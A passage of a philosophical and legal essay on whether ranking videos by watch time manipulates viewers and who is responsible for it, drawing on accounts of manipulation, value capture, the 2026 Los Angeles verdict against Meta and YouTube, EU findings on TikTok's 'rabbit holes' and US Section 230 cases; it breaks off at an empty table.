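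Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that a person can manipulate someone through carelessness, without wanting to lead them astray. On his account, a manipulator uses some method to try to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they have to do, think or feel it. Those reasons may well exist. A father who gets his small daughter into her coat with a silly song knows that it is cold outside, but he picked the song because it works. Klenk accepts that this makes much of ordinary life manipulative, including much of what parents and shopkeepers do, and says that manipulation is often permissible.

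Klenk also argues that manipulation need not be hidden. One of his examples is Zaire, who works in online marketing and has no plans for children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly how and why advertisers have targeted her, yet she starts to doubt her decision. If manipulation had to be hidden, her expertise would mean nobody was manipulating her. Requiring it to be hidden also makes it too easy to blame victims, since they could end the manipulation by being more alert.

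Susser and colleagues could reply that once Zaire understands the adverts, she can weigh them like any other pressure. That is plausible for a single advert, but less so for someone who sees them every day for a year.

### A baker, a late-night viewer and an anxious teenager

Three people use a platform that ranks videos by expected watch time. A woman who bakes every weekend gets a video about scoring loaves. A man who meant to stop at midnight is still watching at two in the morning, when one video ends and another begins after a short countdown. A fifteen-year-old who worries about her body has watched a few weight-loss videos to the end, and now her feed is full of them.

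| | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Moving someone away from ideals (Noggle) | Careless influence (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking video | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if only the expected minutes mattered |
| Autoplay at 2 a.m. | Not manipulation, if he understands its purpose | Manipulation only if its designers meant to tempt people | Manipulation, if they would have added it whatever viewers' reasons |
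| Weight-loss videos | Manipulation if someone meant to hide the influence | Manipulation only if someone meant to feed her anxiety | Manipulation, if only the expected minutes mattered |

The baker doesn't know which of her past viewings led to the recommendation. But Susser and colleagues require only that people's ordinary assumptions hold, not that people understand every mechanism that affects them. Smokers correctly assume that health officials put the frightening pictures on cigarette packets to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had instead paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would have been hidden. The baker correctly assumes that the platform knows she likes baking and wants her to watch.

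Klenk's account is less reassuring, because the recommender was indifferent to whether the baker had reason to watch the video. It put the video first because it predicted that she would watch for, say, twenty minutes. If it had predicted twenty-one minutes for a worse video with a more gripping start, it would have chosen that one instead. The baker did have reason to watch the video, but her reasons affected the choice only by raising her predicted viewing time. Klenk's Cardiff University blog post *Rethinking Manipulation* uses YouTube's "watch next" algorithm to illustrate this indifference.

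Ranking by star ratings wouldn't be enough to change this verdict, because Klenk distinguishes caring whether people have reasons to watch a video from caring whether they can see those reasons. A platform could show people their reasons by, for example, telling someone with a dripping tap that one tutorial covers the repair in two minutes and another takes twenty. A language model can now write such a sentence for any video. On Klenk's account, that would help only if the platform added the sentence to inform people and would keep it even if they then watched less.

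The man watching at two in the morning is in much the same position as the martini drinker. He can see the countdown and knows what it is for, so for Susser and colleagues he has simply failed to do what he meant to do. They compare the way Uber lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends to the queues on streaming services, and they call the Uber case complicated. Their verdict on autoplay might change if the platform had learned that this man can resist cooking clips after midnight but not football, and picked the next video accordingly, because that choice would be hidden from him.

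For Noggle, whether adding autoplay is manipulative depends on the designer's reason. A designer who adds it because tired people find it hard to stop watching acts manipulatively, but one who adds it to help people whose hands are messy from cooking does not, even if it also keeps others up late. Cristos Goodrow knew from watching *Under Siege 2* himself that people watch things they later wish they hadn't, but knowing that this happens is different from trying to make it happen.

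Noggle has since developed his view in a 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake, such as acting against their better judgement. Autoplay fits this description whenever it gets someone to keep watching even though they think they should stop.

The teenager's feed resembles a case that Susser and colleagues discuss. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", so that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook said the report was misleading and that the tool wasn't for targeting adverts. Susser and colleagues call the reported practice "manipulative beyond any doubt", and leave open only whether Facebook engaged in it.

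The recommendations made to the girl in this example have all the elements of manipulation except someone who intended it. The system recommends weight-loss videos to her because a model found that people with similar viewing histories watch them for a long time. She may not realise that her feed is responding to her worry, and might conclude that every girl her age is on a diet. By Noggle's ideals, the videos make her weight seem more important to her than it should.

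The people who made the videos may have had such an intention. A creator who frightens girls into trying a diet that he knows doesn't work is manipulating them on any of these accounts. A creator who sincerely believes that girls should be thinner isn't manipulating them on Noggle's account, but his sincerity doesn't excuse him. Noggle says that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear may do something worse than a person who only pretends to be racist, because the sincere racist holds the pernicious belief.

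### When nobody intended it

A platform's engineers could say that software has no intentions and that they intend only for people to watch. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, thinks this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to call recommenders manipulative. The intention would have to belong to the company, to someone who works there or to the algorithm. Companies control their public statements so tightly that these reveal little about what they intend. Every employee may truthfully deny having foreseen the result. And whether an algorithm can intend anything is too disputed to be a sound basis for the critics' case.

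The defence is weaker against Klenk, because wanting people to watch without caring what gets them to do so fits his definition of carelessness. In a separate paper, Klenk argues that the algorithms that curate news feeds themselves manipulate users, since they don't intend their influence to reveal anyone's reasons. This argument seems hasty, because a thermostat doesn't intend to reveal reasons either, and it would be strange to call it careless.

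Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, another of Klenk's posts, makes the more promising suggestion that influence can be non-accidental without being intentional if it results from a system's purpose. His example is again YouTube's recommender. Graff describes a similar proposal by Pepp and colleagues, who say that a feature of a person or machine manipulates people only if it is there partly because it tends to influence them in that way. Suppose a friend happens to text you about a concert when you are feeling lonely. Your loneliness may make you accept, but it doesn't explain why your friend sent the text. The weight-loss videos, by contrast, are in the girl's feed because videos like them keep people like her watching.

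Pepp and colleagues' condition also applies to the chess lover. If the recommender keeps offering her cooking videos because narrowing people's tastes has raised watch time before, the effect on her tastes explains the offer, even though nobody chose it. If it offers them only because she watched some yesterday, the change in her tastes is a side effect.

Graff objects that it is often impossible to explain why a neural network produced a particular result. That is true of the details, but engineers who train a model to predict watch time know in general why it ranks one video above another. They may not know whether people keep watching out of interest or anxiety. They could investigate by asking viewers how they feel, or by checking whether people who aren't anxious also keep watching the same videos.

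Graff avoids the problem of intention by treating the wrong as a form of negligence. If a building collapses because a housing company neglected it, the company has wronged its tenants whatever it intended. On this view, influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. This doesn't require proof that a particular viewer lost autonomy, just as we can blame a landlord for leaving asbestos in the walls before anyone develops cancer.

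Autonomy here means roughly the ability to run one's own life. For Graff, this requires that people be able to act for good reasons and that their choices fit their wider projects often enough. His example is Alice, who has decided to spend some of her free evenings learning French. One evening at a club makes little difference to her autonomy. But if she spends most of her evenings acting on passing moods stirred up by her feed, she has less control over her own life, even if each outing was reasonable.

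The baking video fits one of the baker's projects. The man at two in the morning had a plan for the night, and autoplay makes it harder to follow. The girl is at greater risk because, on Graff's account, a loss of self-esteem damages a person's ability to form projects and follow them through. The chess lover's case depends on why she watched chess, which her viewing record can't show. If chess was only a way to pass the evening, she has lost little, but if she was working towards a tournament, the feed has drawn her away from a goal she had chosen.

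*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) also starts from autonomy, and counts manipulation and deception together as one of three ways recommenders may limit it.

Graff's account is the most useful of these for judging a platform, because outsiders can gather evidence about risk more easily than about intentions, but it also depends the most on that evidence. Graff admits that his argument works only if people are generally better able to run their own lives off social media than on it, and his examples are meant to illustrate the risk, not to prove it. Allcott and colleagues' estimate of how much time people lose to self-control problems makes the risk predictable, at least for those who lose the most, but it does not measure how much of the risk comes from ranking by watch time.

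### Whose values does the ranking serve?

A platform can impose values on people without manipulating them. Similarly, a town that builds roads but no pavements makes a choice for people who would rather walk, even if it does so openly.

Ranking by watch time treats every minute of viewing as good, no matter who is watching or what else they would have done with the time. It gives more weight to people who watch a lot than to people who watch little, and it ignores any goal that doesn't show in viewers' behaviour. Two people might each watch forty minutes of guitar lessons a night, one just because they enjoy watching people play and the other because they want to learn. The second would do better with ten minutes of video and thirty of practice. If their viewing records are identical, a recommender that uses only those records will offer them the same videos.

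Stray and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids bad results without also defining good ones, because engineers have to give it some objective. So the complaint about recommending videos for time spent watching has to be that this value is too narrow, or that the people it affects had no say in choosing it, rather than that the platform has values at all.

Stray and colleagues also distinguish control, a say over what the recommender shows, from agency, a say over the rest of one's life. The guitar student has plenty of control if she can ask for more lessons and fewer concerts, but she needs help to stop watching and play. Feeling in control can also mislead people, since research has found that controls with no real effect can make users more satisfied.

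Overriding the ranking for a user's own good also imposes values. Stray and colleagues consider a case where a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research shows that dieting videos are bad for people with one. They ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to override the user's stated wish to see such videos. Most people would probably say yes if the user were fifteen, but with an adult, the platform would be acting on a guess about her health that she never asked it to make.

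### When people adopt the number

The platform applies its measure to people who may not share it, but who can come to adopt it. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore step counters. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more.

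Nguyen calls this value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simpler, usually numerical version of them, and "the simplified version takes over", as he says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). His examples include likes and reposts on Twitter. He thinks such numbers come to dominate our thinking because they are crisp and clear, which gives them an advantage both in our private reasoning and when we justify ourselves to others.

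YouTube may change what its creators value, because it shows them how long people watch. For example, a welder who starts a channel to teach people to weld safely might notice that viewers leave during the safety checks, and shorten them. If she does this for the money and knows that the video is worse, she is responding to an incentive and her values haven't changed. But if she concludes from the viewing figures that the safety checks were the bad part of the video, watch time has replaced her own idea of a good lesson.

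*The Ethics of YouTube*, which Fusato wrote as a student fellow at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, describes a darker case that raises the same question. A man known for eating enormous meals on camera earned money from his videos while fans worried about his health. Outsiders can't tell whether such a creator has come to believe that audience numbers measure a video's quality or makes the videos only for the income.

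Viewers are less exposed to this kind of capture, because most never see their watch time as a score to raise. They do see view counts and likes, and someone may start to think that a video with 57 views can't be worth watching. But gradually coming to prefer short clips is a change of taste, which Nguyen's account doesn't cover unless some simplified measure has replaced the person's own judgement.

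Nguyen's account is a better fit for the people who build recommenders. An engineer who thinks a new version recommends shallower videos has to argue against colleagues who can point to a 0.2 percent gain. Facebook told its engineers to stop using words such as "quality", which would have made that argument even harder. But nobody has measured how common value capture is among creators or engineers, and his evidence is mainly examples that readers will recognise.

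Adopting a number can help: a step counter gets some people out of their chairs, and a graph of when viewers leave can teach a new creator that her introductions drag on. But Nguyen objects that we should tailor our values to ourselves and our communities and keep adjusting them with experience, whereas people captured by a metric buy theirs "off the rack". According to Ohio State University's notice of a talk he gave, *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*, an outside party has usually designed these numbers for its own interests. That is a good reason for creators to be wary of watch time, which YouTube adopted partly because longer viewing brings in more revenue. A creator can still learn from the graph, provided that she could judge her least-watched video to be her best.

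### Can viewers simply ignore it?

Recommendations don't coerce people, because anyone can search for something else, subscribe to channels they trust or close the app. These options are also a fairly good answer to Fusato, who says that personalized videos give users "the illusion of freedom" instead of free and unbiased content, because no list of videos is unbiased and people don't need an unbiased list to be free.

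Users' ability to ignore suggestions is a weaker answer to the charge that the platform imposes its values, because ignoring a list doesn't show them what the platform left off it. Some people are also less able to ignore suggestions than others, and the criticism is about those who are least able to, such as the man at two in the morning.

People are responsible for the influence they choose to have, even though some influence is unavoidable. A defender of ranking videos by watch time may argue that any order favours something. Newest first favours people who post often, and alphabetical order favours channels whose names start with A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway train. Jones can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job off the train just as the doors close.

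The story is unfair to platforms in one way, because Jones wants to harm his rival, while a recommender's designers may wish viewers well. But it shows that designers have to defend the order they chose and can't just say that some order was unavoidable. Whether a platform can call its choice neutral is a separate question.

The strongest reply is that personal ranking may impose less than an editor does. A television scheduler who put a quiz show on at eight chose it for millions of people. A recommender shows baking videos to people who bake and guitar videos to people who play guitar, and it doesn't rank them by which hobby is more worthy. This is a gain in freedom for anyone whose interests no scheduler ever served, and critics of recommenders tend to pass over it quickly.

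But the ranking personalises only the subjects. For everyone on the platform, it judges videos about bread and guitars alike by how long people will watch. Editors disagreed about what was worth showing, and viewers who disliked one editor's judgement could turn to another's. A baker who would rather spend her Saturdays baking than watching other people bake can't express that by choosing different videos. The YouTube users who pressed "Not interested" on videos they knew they would love were trying to express a similar preference, using a button meant for videos they wouldn't enjoy.

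## Is choosing to maximise engagement an ethical choice, and who answers for it?

Someone who presses "Not interested" on a weight-loss video and then watches the next one to the end gives the recommender contradictory signals, and the company has to decide which counts for more. In November 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, accused TikTok of showing people videos "based on viewing time, over their choice to see less of certain content", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). TikTok disputes the findings.

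Critics of maximising engagement make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the choice of objective is open to moral judgement, like a carmaker's decision to skip a safety test. The second is that maximising engagement is the wrong choice. Anyone who defends watch time because platforms should respect viewers' decisions accepts the first claim and rejects the second, since respect is a moral reason.

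### Are the viewers doing it?

Cristos Goodrow came close to that argument in the conversation that AI Podcast Clips published. He said that what outsiders call the algorithm is a lot of software combined with the behaviour of everyone who visits YouTube, and that it would stop working if nobody came tomorrow. When people complain that the algorithm did something, he said, "it could be the viewers are doing that", while the software mostly keeps track and reacts.

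Viewers' own tastes often explain what they watch. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared real viewers with automated accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions, the real viewers watched videos that were more partisan. A company isn't to blame for every taste its customers already have.

But the same viewers can get very different lists. In the invented boxing example, ranking by clicks, by minutes and by valued minutes each put a different video first, and the viewers can't explain the difference because they were identical in all three cases. Goodrow gave a real example in the same conversation. YouTube changed what viewers saw with an early rule that allowed no more than three videos in a row from one channel.

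Recommending videos also requires interpreting what viewers do. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny, when someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss or body image, TikTok's system treats this "as positive signs of interest". An anxious teenager may watch such videos to the end because they worry her. Treating her viewing as a request for more is a decision about what watching means, made by someone other than her.

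### An engineering problem, or just business

A second defence is that choosing an objective is a technical matter. In a 2019 talk, summarised in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* (2020), former YouTube employee Guillaume Chaslot described a self-driving car that shows its passenger adverts. The car will favour long routes and traffic jams if its makers set it to increase advertising time, but not if they set it to arrive quickly and safely. Good engineers could build either car, but they couldn't use their skill at planning routes to decide which one to build.

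The business version of this defence is more serious. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should earn as much as they can for shareholders, within the law and ethical custom. On this view, YouTube may pick any lawful objective, and if the public dislikes the results, its representatives can change the law. Legislators, unlike a team of engineers, answer to voters, which is some reason to leave large social decisions to them.

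That argument is about who should set the limits, though, and choices within those limits can still be right or wrong. Friedman himself said executives must respect ethical custom as well as the law. The law may also lag behind what platforms do. YouTube adopted watch time in 2012, ten years before the European Union passed the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the risks of their recommenders. During that time, the people best placed to notice a problem worked at the platforms.

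### Consent and competition

Nobody has to open YouTube, and people who do can pause, edit or delete their search and watch history. These controls change the data the recommender uses, but they don't change the objective YouTube has set for it. A viewer who agrees to watch a video hasn't agreed to that objective, especially when YouTube doesn't publish the objective's weights.

Consent is even weaker for children, and for the TikTok users who told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would prefer that nobody had the app. It can't cover people who never use the platform but catch a disease from someone who refused a vaccine because of a video. Consent does matter, because an adult who knows what autoplay is for and leaves it on has less to complain about than a ten-year-old who has never known an app without it. But that makes consent a reason to think that maximising engagement is permissible,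 which is itself a moral judgement.

Another common reply is that if one platform stopped chasing watch time, a rival would take its audience and nobody would be better off. Some simple algebra shows when this is true. Let $h$ be the harm per hour of viewing under the present ranking, $h'$ the harm per hour after a reform, $r$ the harm per hour on the rival platform and $s$ the share of viewing that moves there. If total viewing stays the same, the reform reduces harm when

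$$(1-s)\,h' + s\,r < h.$$

If the rival is as harmful as the platform was before the reform ($r = h$), any reform that lowers the platform's harm helps unless every viewer leaves. If the rival is twice as harmful as that and the reform halves the platform's harm, the reform helps as long as less than a third of the viewing moves to the rival.

A moderate change seems unlikely to cause losses that large. Moving Facebook users to a chronological feed, a drastic change, cut the time they spent there by 20 percent in three months. A video platform might lose viewers faster, because people stay on a social network partly for their friends. On the other hand, YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos eventually increased viewing.

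Competition does constrain companies. Meta pushed Reels because TikTok was drawing its users away, and an executive who gives up a tenth of the audience may soon lose the job. This pressure is a good argument for a rule that binds every platform at once, so competition is a poor excuse for a company that opposes such a rule.

Every objective favours somebody's values, so nobody can build the neutral ranking that some critics ask for. A defender of engagement may argue that choosing it is therefore no more a moral choice than choosing any other objective. But some choices are still worse than others. A hospital has to treat its patients in some order, and treating the richest first would be worse than treating the sickest first. Whoever chooses an objective has to defend it, and critics of watch time have to name one that would do better.

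### What the companies could foresee

The case that maximising engagement is wrong, and not just open to judgement, begins with the fact that we blame people more for harm they could see coming. Goodrow said that YouTube tests almost every change in experiments lasting from a week to several months, and that it measures hundreds of variables in each. Few businesses have ever been able to observe the effects of their decisions so closely. If a platform doesn't know whether a change leaves people more tired or more anxious, that is usually because it hasn't asked them.

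TikTok considered some of the risks in the assessment it filed in 2025 under the Digital Services Act, which Isola (2026) describes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. The company acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeatedly seeing the same kind of video may harm their well-being even if each video complies with TikTok's rules. It rated the wider group of "Online Engagement Risks" as likely to occur and medium-high in severity before safeguards, and as medium overall after accounting for them.

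Those ratings don't show how much harm the recommender does, because the group also includes dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. Isola also finds a gap in the evidence for the lower rating, which TikTok supported partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. The safeguard spreads out similar videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works.

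That safeguard is also evidence that TikTok had an alternative. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports on Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16 in February 2022. His feed had been showing him video after video about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10 percent of users from whom the company had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

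Nobody can know whether those changes would have saved him. Companies also use control groups to find out whether a safeguard works, and a platform that never tested its safeguards would deserve blame too. But a tenth of all users is far more than most such tests need. Luo and colleagues detected a 2 percent change in viewing on a Chinese platform with 100,000 people in each group. TikTok could have kept the group small and left teenagers out of it.

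### One minute, a billion people

Platforms also have so many users that a trivial effect on each one adds up to a large effect overall. If a change to the ranking makes a billion people each watch for one extra minute a day, total viewing rises by about 16.7 million hours a day. A person who lives for 80 years and sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 467,000 hours, so the extra viewing takes up roughly 36 waking lifetimes every day.

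A fair objection is that no single person loses any of these 36 lives. A billion people each lose a minute a day, which hardly any of them would notice, and many philosophers doubt that tiny losses to many people add up to something as bad as a great loss to a few. By Allcott and colleagues' estimate, an unwanted minute costs a person about half a cent. Across a billion people, that comes to $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year, but nobody is badly off because of it.

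But an average of one extra minute each for a billion people could also mean one extra hour each for 16.7 million people and nothing for everyone else. Someone who loses an hour of sleep every night does have a serious complaint. Allcott and colleagues found that unwanted use was very uneven, so the extra time may be concentrated in this way.

An extra minute a day for a billion people adds up to 16.7 million hours a day. Those hours could be good or bad for viewers, depending on whether they enjoy them and would choose them again. The more hours are involved, the more trouble a company should take to find out. A survey that would be an extravagance for a local cinema takes little effort compared with the amount of time at stake here.

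### Flat-earth videos with happy viewers

Platforms also overrule engagement already, so it is hard for them to argue that they shouldn't. YouTube began keeping racy and violent videos out of its recommendations in 2011, demoted tabloid-style videos in 2015, and in 2016 began removing recommendations for videos that might show children in risky situations.

In 2019 YouTube began to address what it calls borderline content, videos that come close to breaking its rules but do not. Its examples include videos claiming that the Moon landing was faked or that orange juice can cure cancer. Human evaluators follow published guidelines to judge whether a video is inaccurate or misleading, intolerant, or potentially harmful. A model trained on their judgements then scores every video on the site, and YouTube demotes any that the model classes as borderline.

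Watch time in the United States fell by 70 percent for borderline videos that YouTube recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to. By 2021 the company aimed to keep views of recommended borderline videos below 0.5 percent of all views. At that rate, someone who watches 20 videos a day would see one recommended borderline video about every ten days.

The policy applies even to videos that satisfy their viewers, such as the flat-earth ones Goodrow mentioned. Clicks, watch time, surveys and likes are important, he wrote, but "they can be overruled by our commitment to meeting our responsibility" to YouTube's community and to society. That is a moral reason, and a company that acts on it cannot also claim that its recommendations only reflect what viewers do.

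A sceptic could say that YouTube gave up very little. Goodrow also wrote that most viewers don't want borderline videos, that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than other videos about the Earth's shape, and that many advertisers refuse to appear beside such material. "Responsibility is good for business," he concluded. If so, the policy shows that YouTube can put other goals ahead of engagement, but not that it will do so when that would seriously hurt its business.

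YouTube demotes a false video even if a satisfied viewer watches it for ten minutes, but its borderline policy does nothing about a harmless video that keeps a tired viewer up until two in the morning. Mill's distinction between harming others and harming oneself might justify this difference, since false medical advice can hurt people who never saw the video. But a flat-earth video hurts almost nobody, so YouTube's refusal to recommend it makes more sense if a recommendation is a kind of endorsement and companies are responsible for what they endorse.

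Demoting borderline videos raises its own moral problem, because it lets one company decide which claims are too doubtful to spread. Goodrow explained that YouTube leaves these videos on the site partly because misinformation changes quickly and "often lacks a clear consensus". That uncertainty is also a reason to demote them carefully, particularly because creators can contest a deletion more easily than an unannounced drop in recommendations.

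### Many hands

If maximising watch time wrongs anyone, many people have a part in it. An executive sets the goal, a manager turns it into a quarterly target, an engineer adjusts a weight, a creator pads a video, and the viewer keeps watching. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that it is hard to find anyone responsible for the result.

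In his talk, Chaslot said that while working at YouTube he had noticed its recommendations tended towards extreme and divisive videos. He linked this to the rise in watch time and raised it with his team. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, his colleagues at first had very little incentive to act, because they feared that a fix would reduce watch time, which the team was there to increase. Chaslot also criticised the separation between the systems that promote engagement and those that enforce policy. Under that arrangement, one group can increase the spread of a bad video by doing its job, while another group has the job of limiting it.

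This is one former employee's account, reported second-hand, and Goodrow disputes part of it, saying that by 2021 YouTube had seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average than others. Both men could be right, since a few extreme videos can do very well even if most fail. Chaslot's point about incentives is believable either way, because even an engineer who isn't callous would need unusual determination to argue for less watch time when their success depends on it.

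Each engineer can also truthfully say that their own contribution was tiny. Suppose that every launch adds 0.2 percent to watch time. After a hundred launches, people are watching

$$1.002^{100} \approx 1.22$$

times as much, so an hour a day has become an hour and thirteen minutes. No single launch made a difference that any viewer could feel.

Derek Parfit described a much grimmer version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but together they inflict terrible pain. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly, because each knows that he is one of a group whose acts together do great harm. Engineers who improve a recommender are not torturers, and most of their launches may do good. But Parfit's case shows that "my change was too small to matter" is no excuse when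 people know what their changes add up to.

Responsibility should therefore depend on how much each person knows and controls. The executives who choose the goal and tie pay to it know and control the most. An engineer who tunes one weight knows and controls less, and has done a good deal by reporting a problem, as Chaslot says he did. Creators are responsible for their own tricks. Viewers have some control over how they spend their time, but they know the least about how the system works and can't change its objective. The company can be responsible even when no employee could have prevented the result, because it can change the goal, pay compensation and keep records of what it learned.

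### The Los Angeles verdict

American law already treats companies this way in negligence cases, which don't require proof that anyone intended harm. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health.

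Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they said could lead to longer and less intentional use. YouTube argued it isn't a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

Good Morning America reported that ten jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question, including whether the companies had failed to warn of dangers, and two sided with the defence. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta 70 percent responsible and YouTube 30 percent. It added $3 million in punitive damages, which Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) lists as $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against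 YouTube. YouTube's share of the total is $1.8 million.

Paying $1.8 million would barely affect Google, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. If YouTube had to pay the same amount in 2,000 of them, the total would be $3.6 billion.

The verdict is narrower than many headlines suggested. The jurors decided that the platforms' design had harmed one person who started using them very young, and to find negligence they only had to think this more likely than not. They didn't decide whether ranking by watch time puts worse videos first, because Judge Carolyn Kuhl repeatedly told them not to consider content (The American Bazaar, 2026). They also didn't have to weigh the woman's losses against what other people gain from the same features, as someone judging the objective as a whole would.

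The punitive damages come closer to moral blame, because California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. On 9 June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. She found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive award, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). The Lanier Law Firm, which represented the plaintiff, says in *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict* that she found substantial evidence that both companies had consciously disregarded the safety of children who used their platforms.

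Meta and YouTube both filed notices of appeal in July, so the verdict could still be overturned. If the appeal court found too little evidence that YouTube had harmed the woman, the moral case against YouTube would be weaker too. But if the court found that a federal statute protects YouTube from such claims, YouTube might still have treated her carelessly.

### Europe's case against viewing time

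The European cases address the ranking itself more directly. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks that arise from their design, including their recommenders, and under Article 35 they must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. TikTok called this picture "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission issued preliminary findings about the protection of minors in July.

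The findings of 6 November concern what officials call rabbit holes, where the feed keeps recommending similar videos on a potentially harmful subject, whether or not the videos become more extreme. Martin reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. One such video may be harmless, but officials argue that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable person's mental health.

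A Commission official said that the case addressed "a business model", and officials believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere. The Commission found TikTok's existing safeguards ineffective, saying that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "Not interested" stops working after a while. It suggests, among other changes, that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose recommendations (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

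In effect, the Commission argues that TikTok treated watching as evidence that people wanted more, and that for some subjects and some people it isn't. If the Commission confirms its findings, it could fine TikTok up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

TikTok replied that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresent how its platform works, and that it gives people direct control over what they see. The company can now examine the evidence and respond before any final decision. Outsiders can't yet judge who is right, partly because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. Amnesty International has published tests with similar findings. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, describes a child's account whose feed went from a few sad videos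 to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in under an hour. Such a test shows what the feed offers, but not how often real children get feeds like this or how they are affected.

Even a confirmed breach would not be a finding that engagement ranking is wrong. The Act requires platforms to investigate and reduce risk, so one platform could break it by assessing a small risk badly, while another could comply fully even though its adult users kept watching more than they would like. But the Act does make the platform responsible for examining those risks. Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems itself, and the Commission complains that it failed to analyse them properly or to act effectively on what it knew.

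The Commission is also investigating Facebook and Instagram over similar effects, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). In September the Commission proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying on engagement signals alone when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision. Dittmer wants regulators to go further and set binding design standards in advance, because under the present system they must prove, slowly, that each platform's own measures fall short.

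### Whose speech is a recommendation?

In the United States, platforms have two legal defences that Europe lacks. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects a platform from liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment protects the platform's own speech from the government. The two are in tension, so it matters whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech or only passes on somebody else's.

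The Supreme Court addressed part of this question in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, had challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform engages in expression, much like a newspaper editor, when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, and it gave YouTube's homepage as an example.

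The majority said this reasoning did not deal with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any independent standard of content. That describes a pure watch-time ranking quite well. YouTube's ranking is harder to classify, because its borderline policy applies such a standard on top of signals from viewers.

A month later, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this argument against a platform. TikTok's feed had shown a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, a video of a dangerous challenge. She died after trying it, and her mother sued. Citing *Moody*, the judges reasoned that if curating a feed is a platform's own expression, TikTok's recommendation was its own speech, and Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. They revived much of the lawsuit and sent it back to the trial court.

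Other judges disagree. In February 2025, in *M.P. v. Meta*, a federal appeals court in Virginia held that Section 230 did protect Facebook from a claim about how its algorithm spread racist material, because arranging other people's posts is part of what publishers do. On this view, an act can be both expression and publishing, so a company can claim both protections without contradicting itself.

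In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl instead treated autoplay and similar features as design, and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment shields the companies from liability for it. Meta says this reasoning improperly gets around both protections, and expects to win on appeal.

| How a court sees the recommendation | First Amendment defence | Section 230 defence |
|---|---|---|
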